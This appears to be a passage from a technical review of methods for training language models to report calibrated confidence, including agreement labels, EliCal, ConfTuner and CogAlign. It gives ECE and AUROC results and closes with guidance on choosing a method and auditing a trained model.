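If the removal was random within the level, it did not bias the map. But it did change the ECE, which weights each level by how common it is. For GPT-4.1-mini, the ECE of agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.32 on the exam questions, from 0.27 to 0.33 on mathematics and from 0.08 to 0.16 on trivia. Uncorrected agreement on trivia in its usual proportions was therefore already as well calibrated as the trained model was on the altered test set, so the map's benefit there may be much smaller than the drop from 0.23 to 0.08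 suggests. For Llama, agreement had an ECE of 0.03 even on the altered trivia set, so the map had almost nothing to correct. Fine-tuning added some error, and the trained model's ECE was 0.08.

Removing the random number ε made little difference to the average ECE (0.05 without it, 0.04 with it) or the average AUROC (0.77 without it, 0.76 with it). However, on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini stated 81 different confidence values with the noise and 12 without it. The extra values look more precise but carry no more information about whether an answer is right.

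The researchers also trained the models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question whose sampled answers agreed more, so these examples needed no grades. The comparisons alone did not improve the models' stated confidence. Combined with the corrected labels, they lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.18 to 0.15 on the medical questions and from 0.20 to 0.15 on the legal ones. On TruthfulQA, its ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.13, still above the original 0.10.

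### Training on agreement, then on grades

EliCal, a method from Ni and colleagues, first trains a model to predict how much its own sampled answers agree on a very large number of questions, then trains it further on a small set of questions with graded answers.

They keep the model's original parameters fixed and add small trainable matrices to its layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A new output layer reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and produces a number ĉ. The confidence therefore comes before the answer and never appears as text, so it is not verbalized confidence. Both stages minimize the average squared error (ĉ − c)², but with different labels c:

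| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 567,647 | 1,000 |
| Label | share of 20 samples that match the greedy answer | share of 20 samples that match the answer key |
| Needs an answer key | no | yes |

The table gives the average AUROC on test questions from the five collections used in training. The last column gives the results of training on correctness labels for all 567,647 questions, with no agreement stage.

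| Model | Agreement only | 1,000 graded only | Agreement, then 1,000 graded | All graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.723 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.833 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, combining agreement labels with a thousand graded questions achieved 98% of the AUROC from grading everything, using less than 0.2% as many graded questions. Calibration also improved, with an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for agreement labels alone and 0.15 for the graded questions alone. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B, where comparing twenty samples directly, without any training, already gave an AUROC of 0.774.

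The averages hide large differences between collections. These are the figures for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 20 samples, no training | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Trained on agreement only | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Trained on 1,000 graded only | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
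| Agreement, then 1,000 graded | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Agreement was barely better than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts from Wikipedia, and it was also weak on ParaRel, whose questions come from templates. The trained model reproduced the quality of its labels almost exactly, so the problem was in the labels rather than the training. Agreement had an ECE of 0.28 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.25 on ParaRel, compared with 0.04 on trivia. This pattern would appear if the model often repeated the same wrong answer, but the paper doesn't count such errors. The need to combine facts can't be the whole explanation, because agreement worked well on HotpotQA, which has the same kind of question.

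The model did have some information about its errors on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the researchers asked for its confidence, with ten examples in the prompt, the stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. Comparing this prompted confidence with the agreement labels on a few hundred graded answers would have exposed the problem before training.

2WikiMultihopQA also supplies a third of the test questions, and the average counts every question equally. About 70% of the improvement from 0.712 to 0.844 therefore comes from this collection. On trivia, adding the graded questions raised the AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.88, below the 0.90 from comparing twenty samples. Grades help most where agreement is a poor guide to correctness, so someone training on trivia-like questions should expect a smaller gain.

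The final AUROC was almost the same whether the agreement labels came from two samples per question (0.844), five (0.845), ten (0.845) or twenty (0.844). A label from two samples can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it is a rough estimate for any single question, but with squared error and half a million questions, most of the noise averages out. With plenty of questions, one can therefore draw fewer samples for each, as long as the loss averages the labels.

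**Unfamiliar questions.** On five other collections, combining agreement with a thousand graded questions gave an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.697 for agreement alone and 0.773 for the graded questions alone. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams very different from the free-text training questions, a model trained on agreement first did better than one trained only on grades, even when both had grades for all the training questions.

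The method used more grading than the figure of a thousand graded questions suggests. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to use by its results on the test questions from the five training collections, which required grades for some 38,000 further questions. This choice probably raised every trained model's scores on those collections a little. It has less effect on the comparison between methods and on the results for unfamiliar questions. The second stage also used twenty graded samples for each question, but another language model did the grading, so people had to supply only one right answer per question.

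### Why retraining can change the ranking

A map sees only the agreement fraction, while a model in training also sees the question. Suppose that the 70 questions with full agreement in the earlier example are of two kinds, trivia and questions that combine several facts, and that nearly all the repeated errors are on the second kind:

| Group | Agreement | Right | Wrong | Confidence after retraining |
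|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1.0 | 38 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Questions that combine facts | 1.0 | 12 | 18 | 0.40 |
| All others | 0.4 | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

A model that learns each group's accuracy has an ECE of zero, like the map, but its AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.80. It now gives 40% confidence to 18 of the 20 repeated errors and 95% to the other two.

A trainer who knows about the two kinds of question could get the same result by fitting a separate map for each. Retraining can also pick up differences that nobody has named, if the model's internal state reflects them. But it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model represents both questions the same way. Even with grades for more than half a million questions, Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of only 0.86.

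This also explains why the map left the AUROC unchanged in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. They had a grade for every training question but used the grades only to compute averages. Two exam questions with agreement of 0.8 got the same label apart from the noise, even if the model was right on one and wrong on the other, so the model could not learn to distinguish them from the labels.

A small number of grades is not enough on its own. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the thousand graded questions has to learn how to report its confidence and, at the same time, how that confidence relates to being right. Training on agreement first teaches the model to report its confidence, so the grades can then be used to correct it.

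### Other ways to use grades

**Predicting correctness from answer similarity.** The modal share reduces all the samples to one number. Li and colleagues keep more of the information by sampling thirty answers and measuring the similarity of every pair. They represent the answers as points in a graph, with the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. Using grades for 4,000 questions, they train a small neural network to predict whether each answer is right from the graph alone, without any of the text.

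Its AUROC was higher than that of the simpler similarity score in all four comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.06, and its ECE was 0.025 or less. Training it on fewer questions made it worse, but not useless:

| Graded questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.770 |
| 300 | 0.062 | 0.786 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.792 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.799 |
| 4,000 | 0.020 | 0.820 |

The network can change the ranking because two questions with the same modal share can have different graphs. But questions whose thirty answers are all identical have the same graph, so the network gives them the same confidence. It also needs thirty samples for every new question. A trainer could avoid that by using the network's output as a label for fine-tuning, much as Xi and colleagues did with their probe.

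*ConfTuner* trains the model on one answer per question instead of repeated samples. The model states its confidence in each answer and learns from whether the answer was right. Each answer is graded 0 or 1, but the tokenized Brier score averages the grades of similar questions, so a model that is right on 71% of them learns to state 71%.

Training used 2,000 graded questions from HotpotQA, with one answer to each. The average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B over five collections fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. SaySelf, which required nine million sampled responses, had an average ECE of 0.249 in the same comparison. The method worked less well for Qwen2.5 7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42 after training. On TruthfulQA, the ECE fell for all three models tested. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because these models started with ECEs of 0.38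 to 0.57, far worse than the 0.10 at which GPT-4.1-mini started.

**Correctness adjusted by the spread of errors.** Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that a plain correctness label hides what kind of mistake a model makes. It is zero both when ten samples give the same wrong answer and when they give ten different ones. Their method, CogAlign, changes the label according to how the wrong answers are spread. Let r be the share of ten samples that are right, u the share that say "I don't know", and H the entropy of the other samples over groups with the same meaning. The label is

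0.25 × (1 − u) × (1 − H ÷ ln 10) if no sample is right

r + 0.25 × (1 − r) × H ÷ ln 10 if at least one is right

In the first formula, H covers only wrong answers, while in the second, "I don't know" counts as one more group. If B is the right answer, some labels are:

| Ten samples | Correctness label | CogAlign label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 B, 6 A | 0.4 | 0.40 |
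| 4 B, 3 A, 2 C, 1 D | 0.4 | 0.47 |

The second formula slightly helps a model that gives the right answer inconsistently, since a right answer with several weak rivals gets a higher label than one with a single strong rival. The first formula limits confidence to 25% when every sample gives the same wrong answer, whereas an agreement label would be 100%. Oddly, though, it gives a higher label to a model that never gives the right answer than to one that gives it once in ten samples. The researchers intend this because they want the label to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, even a false one. A label of zero would be better for a user who wants to know whether the answer is true.

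CogAlign trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls in proportion to the distance between the stated confidence and the label, plus a bonus for a right answer. When similar questions have different labels, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the median label rather than the mean. In the earlier example, where 60% of similar questions have a label of 1.0 and 40% have 0.2, the model would do best by always stating 100%.

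The adjusted labels still did better than plain correctness labels in the researchers' own comparison. On the two datasets used in training, average ECE was 0.075 with adjusted labels and 0.102 with correctness labels for Llama 3 8B, and 0.078 and 0.148 for Mistral 7B. On four datasets not used in training, adjusted labels gave a lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons. CogAlign needs the correct answer to every training question, so it can replace correctness labels but doesn't help a trainer who has few graded answers.

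### Choosing a method

How many questions the trainer can grade largely decides the method:

| Graded questions | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | agreement labels, worded as agreement | repeated errors get full confidence |
| A few hundred | agreement labels corrected by a simple map | the ranking doesn't improve |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | agreement labels first, then grades | requires control over the training |
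| Tens of thousands | correctness labels | cost of the grades |

These boundaries are rough, because each rests on only one or two experiments.

Without graded answers, the trainer can't know how accurate the model is at any level of agreement, so the model should word its confidence as a report of how often its sampled answers agree. Checks by a second model can lower some of the labels but can't determine the correct confidence.

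The first few hundred grades can show whether agreement has a clearly higher AUROC than the model's existing confidence. If it does, the same grades can be used to fit a Platt curve or a map with three or four levels. If the AUROC of agreement is close to 0.5, as on 2WikiMultihopQA, a map will only turn every label into roughly the model's average accuracy. The grades are then better used to train the model directly, and the 2,000 single answers that *ConfTuner* needed are a realistic target.

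When about a thousand graded questions are available, the results of Ni and colleagues favour training on agreement first and then on grades. Adding an output layer or training with squared error requires access to the model's parameters, and companies that sell fine-tuning as a service may allow only ordinary training on text. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini through such a service, where corrected labels written as text are the practical choice.

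Once graded answers are plentiful, training on agreement adds little on questions like those in the training set. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on grades for all its questions, adding the agreement stage raised the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.865. The stage may still be worth including for less familiar questions, since a trainer can collect agreement labels on any topic, including topics without answer keys.

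However many questions are graded, they should resemble the ones users will ask, because a thousand graded trivia answers will not correct a model's confidence in its legal advice.

### Auditing the trained model

An average ECE or AUROC can hide the two cases in which agreement misleads, so the last step is to check the trained model on each of the four cases separately. The trainer takes several hundred new graded questions in their natural proportions and records the model's answer and stated confidence for each. The trainer then samples ten more answers per question and counts how many match the first. Suppose that agreement of at least 0.8 counts as consistent and that 500 questions give these invented results:

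| Case | Questions | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 220 | 0.88 |
| Consistently wrong | 80 | 0.81 |
| Inconsistently right | 70 | 0.45 |
| Inconsistently wrong | 130 | 0.38 |

The trainer should first compare confidence with accuracy at each level of agreement. Of the 300 consistent answers, 73% are right, but the average confidence is 86%, so the model is overconfident by 13 percentage points. Of the 200 inconsistent answers, 35% are right and the average confidence is 40%, a gap of only 5 points. More graded answers, or a better mapping from agreement to confidence, would fix both gaps.

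The difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers at the same level of agreement shows whether the model has learned anything beyond agreement. Here it is only 0.07 in both groups. If the model had learned only to report its agreement, corrected or not, the difference would be close to zero. The AUROC within the consistent group measures the same thing more precisely, and a value near 0.5 means that users can't rely on the stated confidence to catch repeated errors.

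A random sample of the questions in the two misleading cases is worth reading. If the questions answered consistently but wrongly come mainly from one subject or question type, the trainer can grade more questions of that kind and continue training. If many of the questions answered inconsistently but correctly have several valid answers, the trainer can rewrite or relabel them. Some apparent errors will turn out to be mistakes in the answer key.

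The ten samples should come from the trained model, since fine-tuning may have changed how often it gives the same answer. Comparing them with samples from the original model on the same questions shows whether this has happened. If the number of consistently wrong answers has grown, training has reinforced old mistakes, and the trainer should go back to a loss computed only on the stated confidence.
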